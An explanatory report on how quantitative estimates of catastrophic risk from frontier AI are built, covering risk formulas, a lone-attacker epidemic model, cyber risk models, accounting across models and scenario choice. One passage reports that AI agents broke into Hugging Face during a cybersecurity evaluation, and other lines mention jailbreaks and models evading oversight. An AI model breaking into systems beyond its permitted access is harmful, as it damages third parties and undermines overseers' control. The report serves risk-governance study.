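# Modelling choices in quantitative estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

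## How a catastrophic risk estimate for an AI model is built

A catastrophic risk estimate for an AI model is a stated probability, or expected amount, of a defined harm over a defined period, such as a 1% chance per year that a lone attacker starts an epidemic with the model's help. These estimates concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and harms on the scale of mass deaths, crippled infrastructure or AI systems that escape human control. Such events are very rare or have never happened, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from past cases. They instead build the estimate from assumptions about who might cause the harm, how often they would try and how often they would succeed.

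Many of those assumptions have more than one defensible value. A modelling choice, or degree of freedom, is a decision in building an estimate on which competent analysts could reasonably differ. A specification is one complete set of these choices and yields one risk estimate. Two careful teams can use different specifications and get very different estimates from the same test results.

### What a number adds to a capability test

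A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it and with what protections. In deciding, the developer accepts some amount of risk, whether or not it says how much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with its help. Putting a figure on the risk lets outsiders dispute it, compare it with other dangers, or check it against a numeric limit above which a developer may not develop or release the model.

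So far, developers mostly have capability tests, which measure what a model can do, such as answer hard virology questions or break into a practice network. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability is only the source of a risk. For example, a trial might find that AI coaching helps ten more science graduates in every hundred complete a difficult laboratory task. The number of additional epidemics to expect would depend on how many such graduates there are, how many of them want to cause an epidemic, how many would fail outside the laboratory and how far an outbreak would spread, none of which the trial would measure. A capability score also doesn't show how much a safeguard reduces risk, because it doesn't measure the risk itself.

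Numerical estimates may not suit every risk. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, favour quantitative estimates wherever modelling is possible. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate, because organisations already report incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For some other risks, they find the error bars unacceptably wide and prefer carefully chosen scenarios described in words. They think the severity of a loss of control over AI, for instance, is hard to estimate at all. Murray and colleagues, however, argue that errors are harder to identify in verbal estimates. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, researchers can find the mistake, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" gives them much less to check.

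### The formula and its terms

The arithmetic behind an estimate of misuse is a multiplication. Murray and colleagues use four factors:

Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An actor here is a person or group who might carry out the attack. If 1,000 criminals each launch one attack every ten years, 2% of attacks succeed and each success causes $5 million in damage, then the expected damage is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $10 million a year. "Expected" means the long-run average, which for catastrophes combines many years with no harm and a rare year of enormous harm. Leaving out the damage per success gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. When that number is small, it is close to the probability of at least one successful attack in a year.

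Each multiplication applies to one scenario, or threat pathway, which is a defined route from an actor or an AI system to a harm, including the target and method. Modellers usually split the probability of success into steps, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. When there is no attacker to count, such as when an AI system itself causes the harm, a looser version of the formula multiplies how often a chain of events starts by how likely it is to run to its end and by how much harm follows. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover these cases too, but they have tested it almost entirely in cybersecurity.

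The analyst does the calculation twice, with and without the AI model, to isolate what AI contributes. The case without the model is the baseline. Uplift is how much AI increases an actor's success, number of attempts or damage, and it can affect any of the four factors. Added risk, also called marginal risk, is total risk with the model minus baseline risk.

### A worked example: epidemics caused by lone attackers

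The clearest small model of this kind comes from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual probability that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. It compares a baseline without AI help to a case in which a hypothetical future system raises the share of science graduates who succeed at the laboratory stage by ten percentage points, as measured in a randomised trial, and also helps them produce attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Because the capability is assumed and the calculation leaves out all safeguards, the result does not describe the risk from any product on the market.

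The model has six parameters and sorts people into three groups by education. An arrow marks a value that changes when AI help arrives.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Strength of evidence, as Righetti rates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| L: share who could succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
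| O: share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| R: people per million who try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
| E: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |
| Published median, all groups together | | 0.15% → 1.05% a year | | |

In the general formula's terms, A is the number of actors, R is the number of attempts per actor, D is the harm, and L, O and E together make up the probability of success. The evidence is good for A, which can draw on education statistics, and for D, which can draw on a long record of natural epidemics. It is thin for most of the other parameters.

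Without AI, 150,000 biology PhDs × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people, that makes 0.0060 attacks a year. Science graduates add 0.0020 and everyone else 0.0007, for a total of 0.0087. One in five attacks becomes an epidemic, so the probability of an epidemic is about 0.17% a year. With AI, the three groups contribute 0.0121, 0.0436 and 0.0132 attacks a year, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 1.4% a year.

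In the baseline, the PhDs account for about 70% of the risk. In the AI case, the 20 million science graduates account for over 60% of it, so the estimate depends heavily on how much AI can help people with little training. Part of the rise comes from an assumption about motivation. Righetti assumes that people will be more willing to try once they know that success is more likely, and doubles R for the two less expert groups. Without this doubling, the 1.4% falls to about 0.8%. No capability test measured the doubling, and it would be hard to design one that did.

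The published summary mislabels the parameter O. It describes O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the text defines it as the share who get past real-world obstacles and succeed. The AI case shows that the text's definition is right. If 67%, 33% and 33% are the shares who succeed, the estimate is 1.4%, whereas if they are the shares who are stopped, it is 2.4%, more than double the published median. The baseline doesn't help to decide between the two readings because it happens to be 0.17% under both. The value of O for the two larger groups is also inconsistent. It is 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in a sentence in the text, which would give estimates with AI help of roughly 1.4%, 1.1% and 2.0%. These inconsistencies don't invalidate the model, and readers can find them only because Righetti published every input.

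Even with the right reading, the hand calculation gives results above the published 0.15% and 1.05%. Those figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each parameter from a range of plausible values and combines them, 100,000 times. Most of the ranges have a long tail of high values, which pulls the average above the median. For biology PhDs, the laboratory success rate runs from 5% to 50%. A lognormal distribution fitted to that range has a median near 16% and an average near 20%, and the table lists 20%. Multiplying several entries that are above their own medians tends to give a product above the simulation's median.

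The gap is wider for deaths. D ranges from 100,000 to 10 million, and its median on the same kind of curve is about 1 million, far below the 2.5 million in the table. Multiplying the point values gives about 4,300 deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it, while Righetti's medians are 2,000 and 14,000. Both pairs are calculated correctly, but they summarise the uncertain quantities differently, so whoever reports the estimate has to choose between them.

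The medians are very uncertain. The 90% range for the probability of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% a year in the baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% with AI, so the two ranges overlap from 0.15% to 1.4%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their medians were a little lower, 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read a draft with Righetti's figures before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

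If the limit for this scenario were 1% a year, the published total of 1.05% would exceed it, and the hand calculation would clearly exceed it. The added risk of 0.9 percentage points would be within the limit, and the reviewers' total would be well within it. All four figures rely on the same model structure and the same assumed AI system.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most elaborate attempt so far concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Each covers one type of attack and uses the four factors above, with harm measured in dollars of economic damage a year. The team took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and the baseline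 from threat reports, past cases and expert review. It then linked the factors to AI systems' scores on two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, so that a better score translates into, for example, more attackers or a higher chance of success. For one of the risk models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated these effects in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight, language models acting as experts produced the estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and published them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

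### Where numeric limits stand

Other dangerous industries have had numeric limits for decades, and aviation is the standard model. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this into one catastrophic event in about 114,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. AI risk estimates rest on much less evidence. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and draw on an enormous record of flights, whereas one of the methods behind Righetti's figure for how many people would try relies on roughly two comparable cases in thirty years.

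Koessler and colleagues know this, so their proposal is cautious. When their "risk threshold" is a number, it is what this report calls a numeric limit. They propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model capabilities, with which safeguards, would keep the estimated risk below that level. In day-to-day decisions, the company should rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, since it can test for those, and treat the limit as one consideration. They expect several benefits from fixing a level in advance, including that a company would find it harder to persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. The drawbacks they list are that the risk is hard to estimate, harms are awkward to weigh against benefits, and companies have an incentive to produce artificially low numbers. They would give limits a more direct role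 if AI risk estimates became more reliable. SaferAI's advice about its own figures, a year and a half later, suggests that this had not yet happened.

Developers' safety policies follow the capability half of this scheme. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that these policies share tests for dangerous capabilities, tighter security and safeguards when a model approaches a threshold, and conditions for halting if the protections fall short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a second stage in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer judges whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. A numeric limit could be used in making that judgement.

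*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, the level of risk a company is prepared to accept, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The graders work at SaferAI and took their criteria from a framework with SaferAI authors, so the scores reflect a standard that favours quantification. Regardless of the marking scheme, none of the twelve had stated its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability as of late 2025.

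The numbers in these policies set the size of a harm but not its acceptable probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Such thresholds are hard to apply to a risk estimate. Righetti converts the AI case into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year and concludes that it meets OpenAI's definition. But that figure is an average based on a roughly 1% chance that a very large number of people die, and the definition doesn't specify whether a chance of that size counts.

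xAI also has limits on how a model behaves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the company's models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are real numeric thresholds, and xAI can check them. Getting from either one to a probability of catastrophe would take a risk model.

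Regulators have largely left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues say that who should decide is a political question, which developers were answering by default in mid-2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law SB-53 both work through developers' own safety frameworks, so what they can enforce depends a good deal on what developers chose to write down. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use networks of linked probabilities as a basis for better thresholds. Some 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, still give the overall verdict as a phrase such as "low" or "very low". None of the twelve developers graded in 2025 had a probability in its policy, but companies revise their policies often, and a developer or regulator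 may have adopted a numeric limit since.

### The choices in the order in which an analyst meets them

Setting a limit of 1% a year would therefore settle very little until someone had also settled how to calculate the figure that goes up against it. Righetti recalls two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, who used similar models and came to vastly different conclusions. For an AI model, the choices come up in roughly this order:

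1. What the limit counts. Per-model accounting applies it to one model alone, and cumulative accounting applies it to all models of a developer, or of the industry, together. The kind of harm and the period also have to be fixed here.
2. Which scenarios to model, and how finely to divide them by actor, target and method.
3. How much to allow for the unmodelled remainder, the probability of harm by routes that the model leaves out. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by conditional probabilities, analysts enter it as a "leak" term.
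4. Which baseline to measure uplift against: a world with no AI at all, for example, or one in which rival models are already available.
5. How to break a scenario into steps, and how strongly success at one step predicts success at the next.
6. Which experts to ask, and how to do the pooling, that is, how to combine their several estimates into one, for instance by mean or median.
7. How much safeguard credit to give. This is the fraction by which an analyst lowers the estimate on the assumption that protective measures work.
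8. Which curves to draw the uncertain values from, and whether to report the median, the mean or a high percentile of the results. An analyst can also decline to pick a single specification. A multiverse analysis computes the result under every defensible one, and a specification curve plots those results in order of size.

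## Deciding what the limit counts: one model, one developer or the whole industry

Checking an estimate against a limit of 0.1% a year requires first deciding which harm the limit covers, how severe that harm must be, over what period it is measured and whose models count. A developer that can make these decisions itself may be able to bring its estimate under the limit without changing the model or its safeguards.

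### How severe the harm must be

A limit with a lower severity cut-off counts more events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, that is about 4% a year for the smaller harm and 0.04% or 0.2% a year for the larger one. The forecast risk would therefore exceed a limit of 1% a year if the limit counted the smaller harm, but would be well below it if the limit counted only the larger one.

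The cut-off matters less when nearly all the events in a scenario are large. Righetti's 1.05% a year is for epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution and his range of 100,000 to 10 million covers 90% of the probability, raising the cut-off to 100,000 would lower the estimate only to about 1.0%. A cut-off of 1 million would halve it, and a cut-off of 10 million would reduce it to about 0.05%. A much lower cut-off would add attacks that never become epidemics. If every attack killed at least 50 people, a cut-off of 50 deaths would raise the 1.4% from the hand calculation to nearly 7%.

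Estimates with different cut-offs can look alike. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. These figures are similar to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%, but the survey used a cut-off ten times higher and didn't restrict the cause to lone attackers. The higher cut-off lowers the estimate while the wider range of causes raises it, so the similarity is weak evidence that the two agree.

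Definitions written for policy exclude harms by other criteria as well as size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts "severe harm" at thousands of deaths, which omits an attack that kills 500 people, though OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below that line. The company tracks a risk under the framework only if it is also "net new", meaning that nobody could have produced the same outcome with the tools of 2021, and if the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to public debate would be unlikely to qualify, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria.

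California's cut-off is far lower. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity by the federal government (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

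The words "single incident" may exclude more than either of those exceptions. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that had a higher cut-off of 100 people but counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a gang used a model to extort $20 million from each of 200 companies over a year, the draft could have counted the $4 billion total as one scheme. Under the final wording, each extortion might be a separate incident and fall far below the line. Harm of this kind is already common. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference could consist entirely of incidents too small for California's definition.

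Any single cut-off also treats everything above it alike. An epidemic with 20,000 deaths and one with 10 million each count once towards a limit on epidemics with over 10,000. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries more often set several pairs of death tolls and probabilities, so that the permitted probability falls as the number of deaths rises. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in a hundred billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Some of that gap may arise because the limits cover different amounts of activity.

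### Over what period, where and by what cause

The period changes the figure even when the danger stays the same. The median expert in the 2026 survey puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, if AI progress is rapid, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit over a shorter period has to be stricter to give the same protection. They suggest that twelve months might suit a company's planning, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. An analyst who counts only the harm within a year of release would miss an attack that began in the first month and succeeded in the third year. Counting the harm from all projects that begin during the year, whenever it occurs, would include that attack, but the analyst would have to forecast further ahead.

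Deciding where harm counts is simpler than deciding what caused it. Developers sell their services worldwide and a cyberattack can hit a target in any country, so Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to cover harm anywhere. For causation, the law has a "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. On its own, this test would count far too many harms, because a widely used model contributes slightly to a huge number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only direct effects, such as harm by a malicious user, and leave out indirect ones, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs. This rule has to be set before the estimate is made, or an analyst can exclude an inconvenient route to harm by calling it indirect.

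### Twenty models at 0.1% each

Per-model accounting is the simplest rule to apply. If the limit is 0.1% a year, a model with an estimated risk of 0.1% passes. Now suppose that twenty such models are in service and that each could cause a catastrophe independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2.0%

If the twenty models stay in service for five years, which makes 100 model-years, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, even though every model meets the limit every year. To hold the whole group to 0.1% a year, a regulator would have to limit each model to about 0.005%.

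Real models would not be fully independent, because one jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) might work on all twenty. If all twenty catastrophes always came together, the chance of at least one would be only 0.1%, but all twenty would then happen at once. Whatever the dependence, the probability of at least one lies between 0.1% and 2%, while the expected number of catastrophes stays at 0.02 a year. A developer could therefore meet a cumulative limit on probability more easily by assuming that its models fail together, but this assumption would not help it meet a limit on expected harm.

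Per-model accounting also rewards developers for dividing risk among several models or updates. An assistant with an estimated risk of 0.3% a year, split equally between biology, hacking and unsupervised work by the system, would fail a limit of 0.1%. Three specialised versions at 0.1% each would pass, even though a customer who bought all three would have roughly the same abilities. Similarly, if each monthly update adds 0.02 percentage points and the developer compares it only with the previous month's version, the risk rises by 0.24 points in a year, although no single increase comes near the limit.

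American regulators of rocket launches faced a version of this problem. They used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. Koessler and colleagues draw from this case the general rule that the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be. The same adjustment would work for AI models, but only if the regulator knew in advance how many models there would be.

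A developer might instead count only its newest model. This is reasonable if the developer withdraws the old model when it releases the new one. It is much less reasonable if the old models stay on sale, or if the developer has published their weights (the files that let anyone run a model), which it can't take back. A reviewer can detect all of these manoeuvres by asking for a dated list of every model still in use, showing which ones derive from which, and one estimate for the whole list.

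### Three interchangeable models

Adding up the models' separate risks can also overstate the total. Suppose that three developers offer equally capable models and that any one of the models would give an attacker all the help described in Righetti's AI case. The risk is 0.15% a year if no model is available and 1.05% if at least one is. Removing all three models therefore lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points, but removing only one doesn't lower it at all, because attackers would use another.

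How much of this risk each model adds depends on the rule, and so does whether the model exceeds a limit of, for example, 0.5 points of added risk.

| Rule | Each model, in points | Sum of the three | Verdict at 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a world that still has the other two | 0 | 0 | All three pass |
| Compare with a world that has none of them | 0.9 | 2.7 | All three fail |
| Split the joint effect equally (Shapley) | 0.3 | 0.9 | All three pass |
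| Apply the limit to the group | n/a | 0.9 | The group fails |

Comparing each model with a world that still has its rivals gives the right answer to a narrow question, namely what would happen if one developer withdrew alone. Its customers would lose a useful product, attackers would switch to a rival and the risk would stay at 1.05%. But all three developers can make this argument at once, and together they have raised the risk sevenfold. Koessler and colleagues worry about a further step in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. (Which rivals belong in the comparison is a question about the baseline and comes up again there.)

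Comparing each model with a world that has none of the three avoids this excuse. A developer can also make the calculation without knowing anything about its competitors, and the result doesn't change when one of them releases a model. But the rule counts the same 0.9 points three times, so it would block a third model even though releasing it would make the world no more dangerous.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among those who produced it. Each model's share is the average amount it adds to the risk on arrival, taken over every order in which the models could have arrived. Three models can arrive in six orders. Each comes first in two of them and adds 0.9 points, and in the other four it adds nothing, so its share is 2/6 × 0.9, or 0.3 points. The method also works for models that are not quite interchangeable. If one of the three were more capable and raised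 the risk to 1.25%, its share would include all of the extra 0.2 points and rise to 0.5, while the others would stay at 0.3.

The shares add up to the true total, which neither of the two comparisons achieves. But 0.3 points isn't the effect of any decision a developer could make, and the share shrinks as the market grows. With nine interchangeable models, each has a share of 0.1 points and could meet a limit of 0.1, while the group still adds 0.9. A developer could also reduce each of its models' shares by releasing copies. If one of the three developers releases a second, identical model, each of the four models has a share of 0.225 points, but that developer's total rises from 0.3 to 0.45. Applying the limit to the developer's total therefore removes the incentive to copy. The calculation is also demanding because it needs a risk estimate for every possible combination of models, which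 is eight estimates for three models and more than a million for twenty.

A limit on the combined risk from all developers comes closest to what the public has reason to care about. Caputo and colleagues observe that discussions of risk management often concentrate on individual companies' processes, while society accepts the risk from all of them collectively. Such a limit is hard to enforce because no developer can bring the group under it alone. If the allowance is first come, first served, companies also have a reason to rush, since the earliest to release use it up and shut out later ones. Regulators would also need estimates that they could combine, which is why Caputo and colleagues call for more standardised practice, including methods for integrating companies' assessments and working out what each company contributes.

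A regulator could combine these rules by capping the industry's total risk, using Shapley shares to decide how much each developer must cut when the total exceeds the cap, and keeping a limit for single models as a safeguard against one unusually dangerous release. The regulator would still need an estimate of that total, which no developer has the information to produce.

### Reactors, sites and fleets

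Nuclear regulators had to choose a unit long before AI developers did, and they mostly chose small ones. According to Koessler and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency's limits apply per reactor-year. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Neither unit limits the total for a country's whole fleet. (Aviation's limit per flight hour doesn't either, since the number of accidents it permits grows with traffic.)

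Setting a limit per unit makes more sense for reactors than for AI models because the danger from a reactor falls with distance. Someone who lives near one plant faces little danger from another 500 miles away, so a limit on the nearest plant comes close to limiting that person's total nuclear risk. The American safety goals also rely on distance, considering the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the risk to society within 50 miles.

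This reasoning weakens when several reactors share a site. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Reactors on the same coast are plainly not independent. If they were, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, three particular reactors would melt down in the same year about once in a trillion years. The accident drew attention to multi-unit risk, the risk that one event damages several reactors at once, which separate estimates for each reactor leave out. A limit for the whole site would cover this risk, but each reactor on a large site would then have to meet a stricter standard than an identical reactor standing alone, and a new reactor could put the whole site, including its older reactors, over the limit.

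If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, a fleet of 400 has about a 4% chance of at least one meltdown each year. A country can tolerate a limit per reactor that doesn't cap this total if most accidents stay local. But an epidemic doesn't stay local, and people almost anywhere can reach an online model. AI models are all in effect on the same site, so the nuclear industry's practice of counting single units is a poor precedent for counting single models.

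### What developers and regulators count at present

OpenAI's framework applies deployment by deployment. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, significant changes to how it makes an existing model available, and updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. When OpenAI distils or fine-tunes a model that stayed below the "High" capability threshold, the resulting smaller or adapted version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This makes sense for capability, since a weaker copy can't do more than the original, but less sense for cumulative risk, which can grow with the number of products and users.

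Before OpenAI releases a model above the threshold, an internal committee judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI says the committee considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. OpenAI does not list the cumulative risk from its own earlier models.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI therefore has two severity cut-offs, and a risk estimate for "OpenAI's definition of catastrophe" could refer to either. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, which suggests that the higher cut-off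 still guides its own decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the older framework, so both cut-offs may change.

The European code also appears to lead developers to assess one model at a time. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, drawn mainly from the code, has a section on deciding whether risk is acceptable, followed by one on "similarly safe or safer models". Showing that a new model is no worse than an old one doesn't establish how much risk the two create together. California's definition likewise refers to an incident involving "a frontier model" and to what one developer does with it, and sets no total for the industry.

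Definitions differ on whether they count models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's older framework includes significant internal agents if they substantially advance what AI can do, and requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold. The newer one covers released models and, only "in some cases", internal ones, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. California's definition is wider because it includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. CalMatters reports that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

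A limit that leaves out internal models can miss a good deal of risk. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No customer was using the agents, so a limit that covered only released products would have excluded the risk of that event.

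## Choosing which scenarios to model

Once a limit specifies which harm it counts, the analyst has to list the ways in which that harm could happen. Kaplan and Garrick made this list part of the definition of risk in 1981. They defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Murray and colleagues use the same idea in SaferAI's cyber study. If no two scenarios overlap, then

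Expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

where p is the probability of each scenario in the period and x is the harm it causes. A scenario that is missing from the list adds nothing to this sum, however dangerous it is, so the total is only as complete as the list.

Even careful analysts have to leave out most scenarios. In SaferAI's experience, experts need up to a month of part-time work to estimate how AI affects a single scenario.

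### From 560 combinations to nine

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a cyberattack by its actor, target and method, using a published classification for each. Actors range from hobbyists to the most capable states. Targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and methods come from a study of real incidents. Combining them gives 560 possible scenarios, the number that five levels of actor, sixteen sectors and seven kinds of attack would give.

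The number of possible combinations depends on how finely actors, methods and sectors are classified. The cyber study merged the sectors into four groups, which would reduce the 560 combinations to 140 if the actors and methods stayed the same. Its nine scenarios are 1.6% of 560 or 6.4% of 140, and neither percentage measures how much of the risk they cover.

Splitting scenarios finely can also hide risk. Suppose an analyst drops every scenario with a probability below 0.01% a year. A scenario at 0.1% stays in, but if the analyst first splits it into twenty variants at 0.005% each, all twenty are dropped. A reviewer can prevent this by applying the cut-off to groups of related scenarios.

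SaferAI's team used four filters and repeated advice from four cybersecurity experts to choose its nine scenarios. The scenarios include phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks by criminal gangs, disruption of infrastructure by states and espionage by the most capable states. Each filter affects the total risk estimate differently.

One way to choose scenarios is to favour attacks that have been common in the past. This probably captures much of today's damage, but it works less well for estimating the risk that AI adds, since AI may make the biggest difference to attacks that are rare today because they are difficult.

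The team also removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This hardly lowers the baseline, since such attacks almost never happen, but an AI system that made them realistic could add a lot of risk. The usual calculation, which multiplies baseline values, would struggle to show this increase. In the study's example of amateurs attacking a uranium plant, the numbers of attackers and attempts without AI are both zero, so multiplying them still gives zero. The team explored part of this problem by modelling both small and large targets for ransomware and for infrastructure attacks, to see whether AI would help attackers move up to bigger victims. The ransomware results gave no clear sign that it would.

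The team also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. Leaving out the others understates total risk but should barely change the estimate of added risk, if the expectation is right. However, this filter uses a guess about uplift to choose where uplift is estimated, so a wrong guess about an excluded scenario would go unnoticed. In two of the nine scenarios modelled, the estimated risk with the AI of the time was below the baseline. The team attributes this partly to the language models used as experts, which gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, so the decrease may not be real.

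Finally, the team dropped scenarios that closely resembled others. This avoids double counting when two scenarios describe the same attacks. However, similar attacks on different victims each cause harm. One model might be enough for ransomware against hospitals and ransomware against banks, but a total has to include the losses from both.

To judge these filters, a reviewer needs a list of the rejected combinations and the reason for rejecting each. Even a rough estimate of the risk from each rejected group would show whether the omitted risk is likely to be small.

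### Familiar attacks and narrow definitions

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks. Experts had suggested that AI could bring new actors, targets and methods together, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with an AI worm. The team thinks leaving such attacks out may be justified because its estimates cover only the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk.

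About six months later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) argued that AI agents make more adaptable worms possible. Scientific American reported that the prototype existed only in an isolated virtual environment. A laboratory prototype causes no losses, so SaferAI's assumption may still hold for the twelve months it covers. The assumption would be much harder to defend in a model used for five years.

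In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to make their estimates more accurate, which left less of the total risk covered. For example, one of the nine scenarios concerns criminals who steal passwords and sell them. Buyers can use the passwords in many ways, but the team modelled only ransomware. It also counted only economic damage, although attacks on infrastructure can kill people. The team says that covering more of the risk at the same accuracy would require building many more models.

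### Righetti's lone attackers

Righetti's model of epidemics covers a single scenario. His taxonomy of biological misuse has five kinds of attacker, five kinds of biological agent, four ways of obtaining one and four routes to harm, for 400 combinations in all. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who make and deliberately release an epidemic virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It leaves out state weapons programmes, laboratory accidents and weapons that don't cause epidemics. It also excludes two of the best-known cases in the field. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that worked on weapons of mass destruction, had too many members, and the anthrax letters of 2001 did not start an epidemic.

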